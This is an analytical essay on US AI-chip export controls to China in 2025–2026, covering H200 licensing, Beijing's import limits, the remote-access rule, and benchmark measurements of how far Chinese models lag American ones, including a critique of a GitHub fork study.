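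Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the following quarter if geopolitical issues eased. They came to $50 million, as the market research firm TrendForce recounts. Earlier buyers had paid about $12,000 per chip, so at that price:

$50 million ÷ $12,000 × 0.15 ≈ 625 H100 equivalents

That is less than the remote-access rule now lets a single data centre provide to a Chinese company without a licence.

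Kress blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Some companies had also stocked up before April. But Huawei can hardly have improved enough in a few months to explain such a large collapse. Beijing was also discouraging purchases. On 31 July, about two weeks after the reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but the press soon reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20.

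### What the H200 rule allowed

In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20. But the January 2026 rule offered case-by-case review only to exporters that met a long list of conditions, several of which were unrelated to military use.

The most important condition is the Bureau of Industry and Security's cap on China's total purchases of a chip, set at 50% of what American customers have received. If American customers had received 1.8 million H200s, for example, China could buy 900,000. Many American buyers have moved on to newer chips, so the cap probably wouldn't rise much. The exporter must also show that its sales to China will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers need for similar or better chips.

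The chips also have to pass through the United States for laboratory testing, although TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The laboratory may test only a sample from each shipment. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that shipments from any other country to China still face a presumption of denial. President Trump imposed a 25% duty on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to foreign customers, which gives the government its share of each sale. The government may require this route because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

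Organisations on the Entity List and military users may not buy the chips or use them remotely, so the buyer has to screen its own customers. The exporter also gives BIS a list of remote users located or headquartered in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

Another condition applies if the buyer rents out its computing power. According to Baker McKenzie, the exporter must then verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on the chips to a user not named on the licence, unless BIS authorises it. Publishing weights transfers them to everybody, so if the condition is read literally, a lab that trained a model on licensed H200s rented from Alibaba's cloud could not publish the weights without BIS's permission.

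BIS may not read the condition that way, since US export law generally does not restrict published information, and a Chinese lab seems very unlikely to ask the US government for permission before uploading a file. But BIS could cite the condition when refusing the next licence. A strict military-only rule would presumably drop the condition, so the H200 rule is less permissive for open models than its treatment of civilian buyers suggests.

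### How many chips arrived

BIS predicted that the rule would bring in about 100 more licence applications a year. From December 2025 to May 2026, exporters applied to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved about a quarter of those chips. These figures come from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November, as described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

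Tencent got permission to buy 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) also reports approvals of 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the department added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences.

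That list does not in itself restrict exports, so BIS did not break its own rule. But the approvals are evidence of how officials would apply a military-only rule. Alibaba had looked like the hard case among publishers of open models. BIS, under a White House that wanted the sales, treated it as civilian enough, though a different administration might not.

Very few of these chips had reached Chinese data centres by late 2026.

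| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Exporters applied to send, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million (Nvidia and AMD) |
| BIS approved | 879,868 (Nvidia and AMD) |
| Beijing's reported limit | Fewer than 200,000 H200s |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s |
| On the mainland, November 2026 | About 40,000 H200s |

The last figure is Grunewald's estimate, and the timing of deliveries is consistent with it. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress, "There have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By November, several big internet companies had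 about that many.

Nvidia's accounts give a rough check. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. An eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in China in late 2025, judging from a price Reuters reported a year later. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips, somewhat more than Grunewald's estimate, but some of the chips may not have got past Hong Kong. The 600,000 H200s waiting there would be worth over $20 billion, so Nvidia cannot have booked most of them as sales.

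The $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, though Jensen Huang's resignation the week before might have contributed. He has since returned. Washington had not withdrawn its permission, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said further restrictions on Nvidia's exports to China were unnecessary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

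The 40,000 chips are very few compared with China's stock of around 2.8 million H100 equivalents. They could matter more to a single company, since 10,000 H200s are enough for a sizeable training run. However, ByteDance, one of the two companies that got the first deliveries, has mostly kept its best models closed. The companies have not said which models they are training on the new chips, and the deliveries are probably too recent to have affected any published model.

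### What Beijing did

China's restrictions built up over more than a year. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

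Beijing reacted to the H200 rule within days. Reuters reported that in January 2026 customs authorities told their agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter China, and that officials told technology companies not to buy it unless they had to. The Information, a technology publication, reported that the government would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research.

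The government later relaxed this a little. In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training, fewer than 200,000 chips in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), also a Reuters story, attributes both the guidance and the figure to The Information.

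China's main economic planning agency has to approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing also wanted companies to keep most of their American-licensed chips in Hong Kong, outside the mainland. Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run them. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 600,000 H200s would need 840 megawatts.

Reserving Nvidia's chips for training makes sense as industrial policy. Chinese chips handle inference more easily than training, so Huawei and its competitors get a large protected market, while the labs keep some access to the hardware they would find hardest to replace. But the policy does little for a lab that has a good model and too few chips to serve it.

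Chinese companies seem to want American chips much more than their government does. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier. A server with the newer Blackwell chips, which BIS does not let Nvidia sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Growing demand and expensive memory probably explain part of the increase. Even so, the H200's price probably would not have tripled in the year it became legal to sell if the January rule had added much to the supply.

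Reuters also reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is about fifteen times Nvidia's licensed sales in its last quarter. The orders may not be filled, and Beijing has blocked a similar card before, but their size suggests that money wouldn't be the main obstacle to buying more American chips.

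### Whether a looser American rule can raise supply

The number of chips that enter China cannot exceed the smallest of four quantities: what Washington permits, what Beijing permits, what Nvidia can supply, and what Chinese companies can afford. In 2026 Beijing's limit was the smallest by a wide margin. If BIS had approved all 3.4 million chips instead of 879,868, probably no more would have arrived.

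A looser rule could still matter, because Beijing apparently limits the number of chips rather than their total computing power. If it kept allowing 200,000 chips a year and companies could choose B300s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, the quota would equal 500,000 H100s instead of 200,000. Beijing might also allow more of a chip that Huawei cannot come close to matching. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) describes Moonshot looking for more Blackwell chips in July for a model significantly larger than its last one, Kimi K3. Labs training models of this size would presumably press Beijing to allow better chips if Washington offered them.

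On the other hand, unlimited sales of Nvidia's best chips would threaten Huawei far more than limited sales of an old one, so Beijing might respond by tightening its quota. Beijing also has reason to doubt that American permission would last under a military-only rule that BIS could repeal as quickly as it adopted it. The United States reversed its ban on the H20 within three months.

Chinese customs officers have no such control over chips that stay abroad, such as B300s that a Chinese lab rents in Malaysia. The H200 rule did not make it easier for Chinese labs to use chips abroad, since it kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and the labs were already renting from other owners. A military-only rule would allow both those sales and the rentals. The effects of losing the rentals have begun to appear under the November 2026 rule.

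### The first weeks of the remote-access rule

The November rule took effect on the 19th, and businesses reacted to it much faster than they had to either loosening. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship servers already on order, and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold. Private companies made these decisions during the grace period, and some may turn out to be overcautious.

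Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* reported within days that Moonshot had cancelled a contract to rent Blackwell Ultra chips (B300s and similar) in Indonesia. Tencent expected its Hunyuan model to be delayed, and Alibaba was using more chips of its own design. TSMC and Samsung had also suspended supplies to China, which could make it harder for Chinese companies to replace the rented chips with their own designs.

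The size of Moonshot's contract gives an idea of what was at stake. A B300 cost $7.19 an hour to rent in late November, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). There are 8,760 hours in a year, so:

$150 million ÷ ($7.19 × 8,760) ≈ 2,400 chips for one year

Even if the contract had run for three years, it would have covered about 800 chips, almost four times the 210 or so that a data centre can provide without a licence.

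The rental price had been $7.72 at the end of October, so it fell by 7% in under a month. Data centres in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. If the rule caused the fall, it suggests that data centres are finding other users for the chips without much trouble. Chinese labs might then have to outbid those users if the rule were later relaxed. But newer chips were also coming onto the market, and rental prices change for many reasons.

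The Business Times also reports the most direct evidence on Chinese models, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and it expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

A simple calculation shows what this would imply. If a new model takes a fixed amount of computation, and computation is all that holds it up, then:

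months between releases = computation needed ÷ computation available per month

For the interval to double, the available computing power must halve. Moonshot would therefore be getting about half of its computing power from abroad, or more if the interval grew beyond a year. If salaries, data and testing also set the pace, Moonshot would have to depend even more on foreign chips for the delay to be the same.

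There are good reasons not to treat the doubling as a forecast. Labs can still use overseas computing by staying below the threshold in unlinked data centres, and BIS may grant some licences. Moonshot could find other chips, or release a smaller model sooner. People close to a company may also exaggerate its difficulties, perhaps to win help from Beijing, although a lab that needs investors has a reason to play them down. Even with a year between major releases, Moonshot's models might not fall six months further behind, because the lab can improve an existing model in the meantime.

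Zhipu, now called Z.AI, seems to be doing this. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of The Business Times' sources said the new restrictions could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion.

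Chips were only part of the reason for Zhipu's delay. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at stopping other developers from distilling their models, which would have slowed Zhipu even with unlimited chips. Both obstacles grew in the same months, so the first Chinese releases of 2027 will not show clearly how much each mattered.

### How closely the H200 sales resemble a military-only rule

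The H200 rule and a military-only rule both assume that the United States can sell an advanced chip to a civilian company in China and keep the Chinese military from using it. The H200 sales therefore gave BIS some practice in separating civilian buyers from military ones, and its approvals suggest that it would allow sales to the big internet companies under a military-only rule. So few chips have been delivered, though, that there is little evidence of whether buyers keep military users out.

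In most other respects a military-only rule would loosen controls much further. It would allow sales of the B300 and its successors, with no cap and no application for each sale. It would not require the 25% duty, the tests in American laboratories or the condition on model weights. These differences suggest that a military-only rule would have a larger effect than the H200 episode did. But the American conditions were not the reason for so few deliveries. BIS approved more than four times as many chips as Beijing was reportedly willing to admit, and Chinese buyers were paying three times the previous year's price for the few they could get.

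The episode is a fairly good guide to what would happen to imports in the first year of a military-only rule, unless better chips changed Beijing's mind. But it is a poor basis for predicting the effect on computing abroad, where such a rule would undo most of what the November rule has done. Moonshot, for example, could immediately sign its Indonesian contract again, because the chips would not have to pass through Chinese customs.

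## The measured gap between Chinese and American models

More chips would matter to people who download Chinese models mainly if the chips made those models better. One possible indication of whether they would is how far Chinese models trail American ones under the present controls. Careful measurements from the spring and summer of 2026 mostly put the best Chinese open-weight models four to eight months behind the best American closed ones. The gap seems to have widened since the autumn, but it is much harder to tell how much of it is due to the chip controls.

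### The lag in months

Researchers often express the gap as a capability lag, the time between a leading model reaching some level of performance and another group of models matching it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index provides a common scale for measuring this lag by combining scores from dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number, with OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, fixed at 150. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of this index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

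The lag shrinks when a Chinese lab releases a strong model, then grows until the next one. In July 2025, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored about 145, slightly more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored four months earlier. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, released in November and December, also scored about 145, less than OpenAI's o3 had scored in April. These scores are uncertain by around three points either way, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the usual pace, so small changes in the lag may reflect only this uncertainty.

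Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared open models with closed ones, whatever their country. They found an average lag of four months since January 2026, against three in an earlier Epoch AI estimate from October 2025. In points, the gap averaged 8. Epoch AI also finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace:

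8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Both figures can be right if the best models improved unusually fast in early 2026. A four-month lag would then be as large a difference in ability as a seven-month lag used to be, and the gap in ability could grow even if the lag in months stayed the same.

CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows its method from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is:

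*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that took somewhat different tests. It then rescales ability so that 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the same month, scored 800:

10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were therefore about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. On a task that GPT-5.5 had a 90% chance of solving, V4 would have had about a 39% chance. CAISI judged V4 to be about as good as GPT-5, and so about eight months behind.

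Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came out in June and did slightly better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so the lag is six months. However, the GLM-5.2 results leave out ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test on which DeepSeek V4 did badly, and this omission may explain part of the improvement from eight months to six.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures only hacking ability. It found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February 2026 on short tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it matched only an American model from November 2025. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025.

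### How the choice of test changes the answer

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI's put the same model eight months behind. The difference comes from which tests they used. These are some of CAISI's results:

| Test | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
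| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% | 42% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 79% | 63% | 46% | Not reported |

Chinese models look nearly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the two best-known public tests but far behind it on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote. Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between two later versions of Opus.

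Benchmark-focused training could explain this. Public questions can leak into training data, and a lab can train a model on similar tasks without making it much better at others. But the hacking puzzles are public too, and Chinese models did badly on those. Alternatively, the science questions may have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

CAISI's tests also have weaknesses. CAISI, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department, and outsiders can't check a private benchmark. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing DeepSeek's results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure it was running the model properly.

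Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, caused a bigger dispute. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). K3 also came third in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, so its strong results were not due only to Moonshot picking favourable tests.

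The British and American institutes then tested K3's hacking ability together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none.

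These results show a large gap in one skill, but they are weak evidence about K3's writing or mathematics. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how they had to host the model. The simulated network also had no defenders. The institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them than the scores suggest.

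Percentages are less informative than any of these measures. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in April, shortly before CAISI announced a gap of eight months. The previous year's Index compared ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If this year's did too, 2.7% of a rating near 1,500 is about 40 points, and the American model would win about 56% of votes, though a model that comes this close can still fail at long, difficult tasks.

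These comparisons cover only released models. American labs use some of their strongest models internally before releasing them, so released Chinese models are further behind the best American models than the comparisons show. Chinese labs may have unreleased models as well.

### Changes since 2022

There are almost no good comparisons for 2022, when the controls began. Since then, Chinese models' lag has gone up and down without an obvious long-term trend. CAISI says the American lead has tended to be roughly eight months over the period it charts, which is close to Epoch AI's average.

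According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research company Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap between Chinese and American models averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

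Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that by early December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places in the Artificial Analysis ranking. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been only 4 points.

Part of the increase from 4 points to 18 comes from a change in the test. The latest version of the index gives 60% of its weight to questions that are not public and 55% to complex tasks in which the model works as an agent. CAISI had already found Chinese models weak in roughly these areas. But Huxiu also reports that the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1. That looks like a real increase, caused mostly by a run of American releases.

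The November rule on remote access can hardly have caused the measured gap, because labs had presumably done most of the training for these models before the rule took effect. Any effect of losing rented chips should appear in 2027, and some forecasters expect a sizeable one. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, which would still be within the range of gaps since 2023.

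### What the labs disclose about their chips

DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, gave an unusually full account of the company's hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, training cost $5.6 million.

That figure became famous as the price of a leading AI model, although according to the same report, it leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying a cluster. A lab that can afford one such training run may still lack the chips for the many experiments that precede it.

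The chip-hours are believable. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so DeepSeek would have needed to get this share of the cluster's peak speed:

3.4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.788 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 34%

This is a normal rate for a large training run. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at the faster 8-bit precision, so it didn't need extraordinary efficiency.

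Later Chinese reports often give a model's size and the amount of training data but not the chip-hours, so outsiders have to estimate the computation. Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known models are below, beside their scores on its index:

| Model | Released | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
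| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

On these figures, Moonshot used about a sixteenth of GPT-5's computation. But computation alone doesn't determine the ranking. Grok 4 used over seven times as much as GPT-5 and scored lower, and Kimi K2 Thinking used a fifth as much as GPT-4 and scored far higher.

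Chinese lab leaders often name chips as their main problem. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. In its 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to its having been trained with less computation. Lin Junyang, then leading Alibaba's Qwen team, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that OpenAI could put enormous computing power into research, while his side used most of its own to meet customer demand.

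These statements deserve some weight because a company hoping to attract investors gains little by advertising a shortage, but it is also more comfortable to blame foreign restrictions than one's own research. DeepSeek's remark about V3.2 is the most useful of the three because it connects the shortage to a specific weakness in one model.

### Training on Huawei chips

If Chinese labs could train as well on Huawei's chips as on American ones, the American controls would matter less with every chip Huawei made. DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's chips is the best-known evidence that they can't yet. Huawei's own researchers have had more success. In 2025 they reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, at 30% of the chips' peak speed. They found it comparable to DeepSeek-R1.

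Large-scale training on Ascend chips is possible, at least for Huawei, which makes the chips and can rewrite the software when something breaks. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware, but that model is far smaller than a leading language model. A lab racing to release its next flagship model has good reason to stay with Nvidia chips if it can get them, even if Huawei's would work eventually.

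Running finished models on Huawei chips is easier. Tao (2026) notes in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that vLLM Ascend, a free program for serving models on Huawei hardware, supports DeepSeek V4 Pro on several kinds of Ascend system. The state-owned Global Times, for which Tao writes, tends to report such progress, but anyone can check this claim because the software is public.

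### The dispute over distillation

Distillation gives a lab another way to make up for scarce chips, because copying a stronger model's answers takes much less inference than finding good solutions by trial and error. American companies forbid customers to use their models' outputs this way.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from Claude. OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek to Congress. Anthropic argued that much of China's fast progress came from American models, and so does not prove that the chip controls have failed.

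DeepSeek gave a different account of its earlier work in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025. It said that V3's training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not added them deliberately. Such pages are hard to avoid when training on recent web data. This explanation does not address Anthropic's later accusation about the accounts.

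The main disagreement is over how much distillation contributes. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 80 billion, about half a percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for V3. However, worked solutions to hard programming tasks can teach a model far more per token than ordinary web pages. Labs use them late in training, when small amounts of good data can change a model's behaviour a lot.

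The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results at hacking, plausibly because American models refuse to write attack code for most customers, which leaves little of it to copy. But Zhipu says in its notes on *GLM-5.3* that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation tests through further training alone, with the same base model. K3 may simply have had less training of that kind.

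American labs have since made distillation harder, which contributed to the delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) names DeepSeek as another lab with a stalled flagship model.

Limits on distillation would probably widen the gap, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. The limits can't stop distillation completely, because a company that sells a model's answers has to show them to its customers. Chinese labs can also learn from American open-weight models where the licences allow it.

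The limits also make chips more valuable, because a lab that can't copy good solutions has to generate its own through reinforcement learning. A military-only rule would give labs more computing power for this, which could partly offset the American companies' defences. Chinese labs facing both chip controls and limits on copying may therefore fall behind by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

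### Why the gap does not measure the controls

Before the controls began in October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, and American labs were still ahead. Removing the controls would therefore not necessarily close the gap. Researchers cannot directly measure how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls, because they have no comparable case to study.

France offers a rough comparison, because French companies have had fairly free access to Nvidia's chips. In April 2025 Alibaba released a model that scored 139 on Epoch AI's index. The next month Mistral, the leading French lab, released one that scored about 135, so access to chips was evidently not enough to put it ahead. But Mistral also had much less money than Alibaba and a smaller pool of engineers nearby, so the controls may still have held Alibaba back.

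Money also affects the gap between Chinese and American models. Caixin Global puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, although its stock market value has since risen to about $65 billion. A lab with that little revenue could not have bought as many chips as OpenAI even if BIS had allowed it. The supply of skilled researchers also matters, and China has many.

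Training data is a less obvious influence on the gap. Labs now buy specially written problems and simulated workplaces to train their models. Dagher (2026) points out in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American companies also sell such data to Chinese labs, and wants Washington to stop them. If it did, the gap might widen without any change in the chip rules.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) puts more emphasis on better algorithms, which let a lab get more from the same chips. It concludes that hardware controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. The table of training operations supports the point about algorithms. But American labs can also use better algorithms, including those Chinese labs publish, and run them on more chips, so efficiency can help a lab reach last year's level with fewer chips without helping it catch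 up.

The controls have also failed to keep all restricted chips from Chinese labs. If those labs stay seven months behind while using smuggled and rented chips, the gap is weak evidence of how far behind they would be without those chips. The gap could even stay steady while the effect of the controls grows, if Chinese researchers were improving faster than American ones but had to use their gains to make up for scarce chips.

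Automating research may make chips matter more. Huxiu reports that Claude now leads 26% of research and development at Anthropic, up from less than 1%. A lab that uses AI agents as researchers needs chips to run them, so a shortage slows its research as well as its training runs. Huxiu also cites an estimate that a leading American lab has the equivalent of 1.8 million B300s, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. DeepSeek would then have the equivalent of at most 50,000 B300s, or about 125,000 H100s.

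### Training a model and serving it

A lab can have enough chips to train a strong model and too few to offer it to many users. Since training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, serving a model uses as much computation as training did once the model has generated three times as many tokens as it trained on. For DeepSeek-V3:

3 × 14.8 trillion ≈ 44 trillion tokens

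A service generating a trillion tokens a day would reach that in about six weeks. Serving continues after training ends, for as long as customers use the model. Chips also usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

So far the chip shortage appears to have hurt serving models more than training them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all trained models only months behind the best American ones, but Zhipu could not keep up with demand for its coding product. Lin's complaint about Alibaba was also that customers were taking up the chips.

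Prices are weaker evidence. In May CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. By December, according to Huxiu, GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, while the more capable GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01. A chip shortage could explain some of that difference, but so could GLM-5.4 using more tokens per answer.

Domestic chips will probably ease the shortage for serving models before they ease it for training. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Tao interviewed, said companies that had planned to run models on H200s would have to revise their plans, and that a long halt in shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips. As Huawei's output grows and rented clusters disappear, the shortage may therefore start to hurt training more than serving.

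Serving customers and developing new models also compete for chips. A lab that assigns most of its chips to paying customers has fewer left for experiments and reinforcement learning, so its next model is worse. More chips for serving could therefore improve later models even if the lab never used them for training.

People who run open-weight models on their own machines would notice a Chinese chip shortage only when the next version came out late or was little better than the last.

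## Whether the controls lead Chinese labs to publish their weights

Better Chinese models would help people who run models on their own machines only if the labs kept publishing the weights. Some critics of the chip controls think the controls are one reason the labs publish them. A lab without enough chips to serve users loses little by letting others run its models. Matthew Eitel of CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote during the Biden administration that China's AI industry was betting on open models partly to avoid relying on American chips. If so, a military-only rule could improve Chinese models but leave people with fewer good ones to download.

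In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for such an effect in records of programmers' activity. They found that interest in open AI code rose after major American policy announcements, much more among developers they classed as Chinese than among those they classed as American. They describe this as an association and don't claim to have proved that the controls caused it, but they suggest that restricting chips may have encouraged a more open and resilient Chinese AI industry.

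### Counting forks around four dates

GitHub is a website where programmers share code in projects called repositories. A developer who wants to modify someone else's project usually starts by "forking" it, which means copying the repository into their own account. GitHub records every public fork and when it was made.

Jin and colleagues counted forks per repository per week in the five weeks around each of four American policy events. Three were the chip controls of 7 October 2022, 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024. The other was the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which mainly subsidises chipmaking in the United States. They separated repositories related to large language models (LLMs) from all others, and forks from China from forks from the United States. For each group they calculated:

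change in week *t* = average forks in week *t* − average forks in the week before the event

This event study assumes that little else changes over a few weeks, so a sudden jump after an announcement is probably related to that announcement. Across the four events, weekly forks of LLM repositories rose by 143 per thousand repositories in the China-associated series and by 12 per thousand in the US series.

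Chinese developers might simply have been busier in those weeks. To allow for this, Jin and colleagues made the same comparison for repositories unrelated to LLMs and subtracted it, which gives a triple difference:

(China LLM change − US LLM change) − (China other change − US other change)

The first bracket is 0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131. If China-associated forks of other repositories had risen by, say, 0.05 more than American ones, the triple difference would be 0.081. The subtraction removes the effects of events that affect all code equally, such as a GitHub outage, but not of events that affect only AI code, such as the release of a popular model.

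### Who counts as Chinese

Jin and colleagues assigned each fork to a country by the hour of day GitHub logged it. They counted forks logged at hour 17 or earlier as Chinese and later ones as American. They call this a time-zone proxy.

GitHub's public log uses Coordinated Universal Time. If Jin and colleagues used it too, their Chinese series covers 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. Beijing time, which should include most Chinese developers. But those hours also include the whole working day in Europe and India, and the series would count a fork made at 10 a.m. in New York or 5 p.m. in California as Chinese.

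The two series also differ in length. The Chinese one covers 18 hours of the day and the American one covers six, so an equal rise at every hour would look three times as large in China. Dividing by the number of hours gives:

China: 0.143 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.008

United States: 0.012 ÷ 6 = 0.002

The Chinese increase is then about four times the American one, rather than twelve times. That is still a sizeable difference, but some of it may have come from other countries, such as Germany or India.

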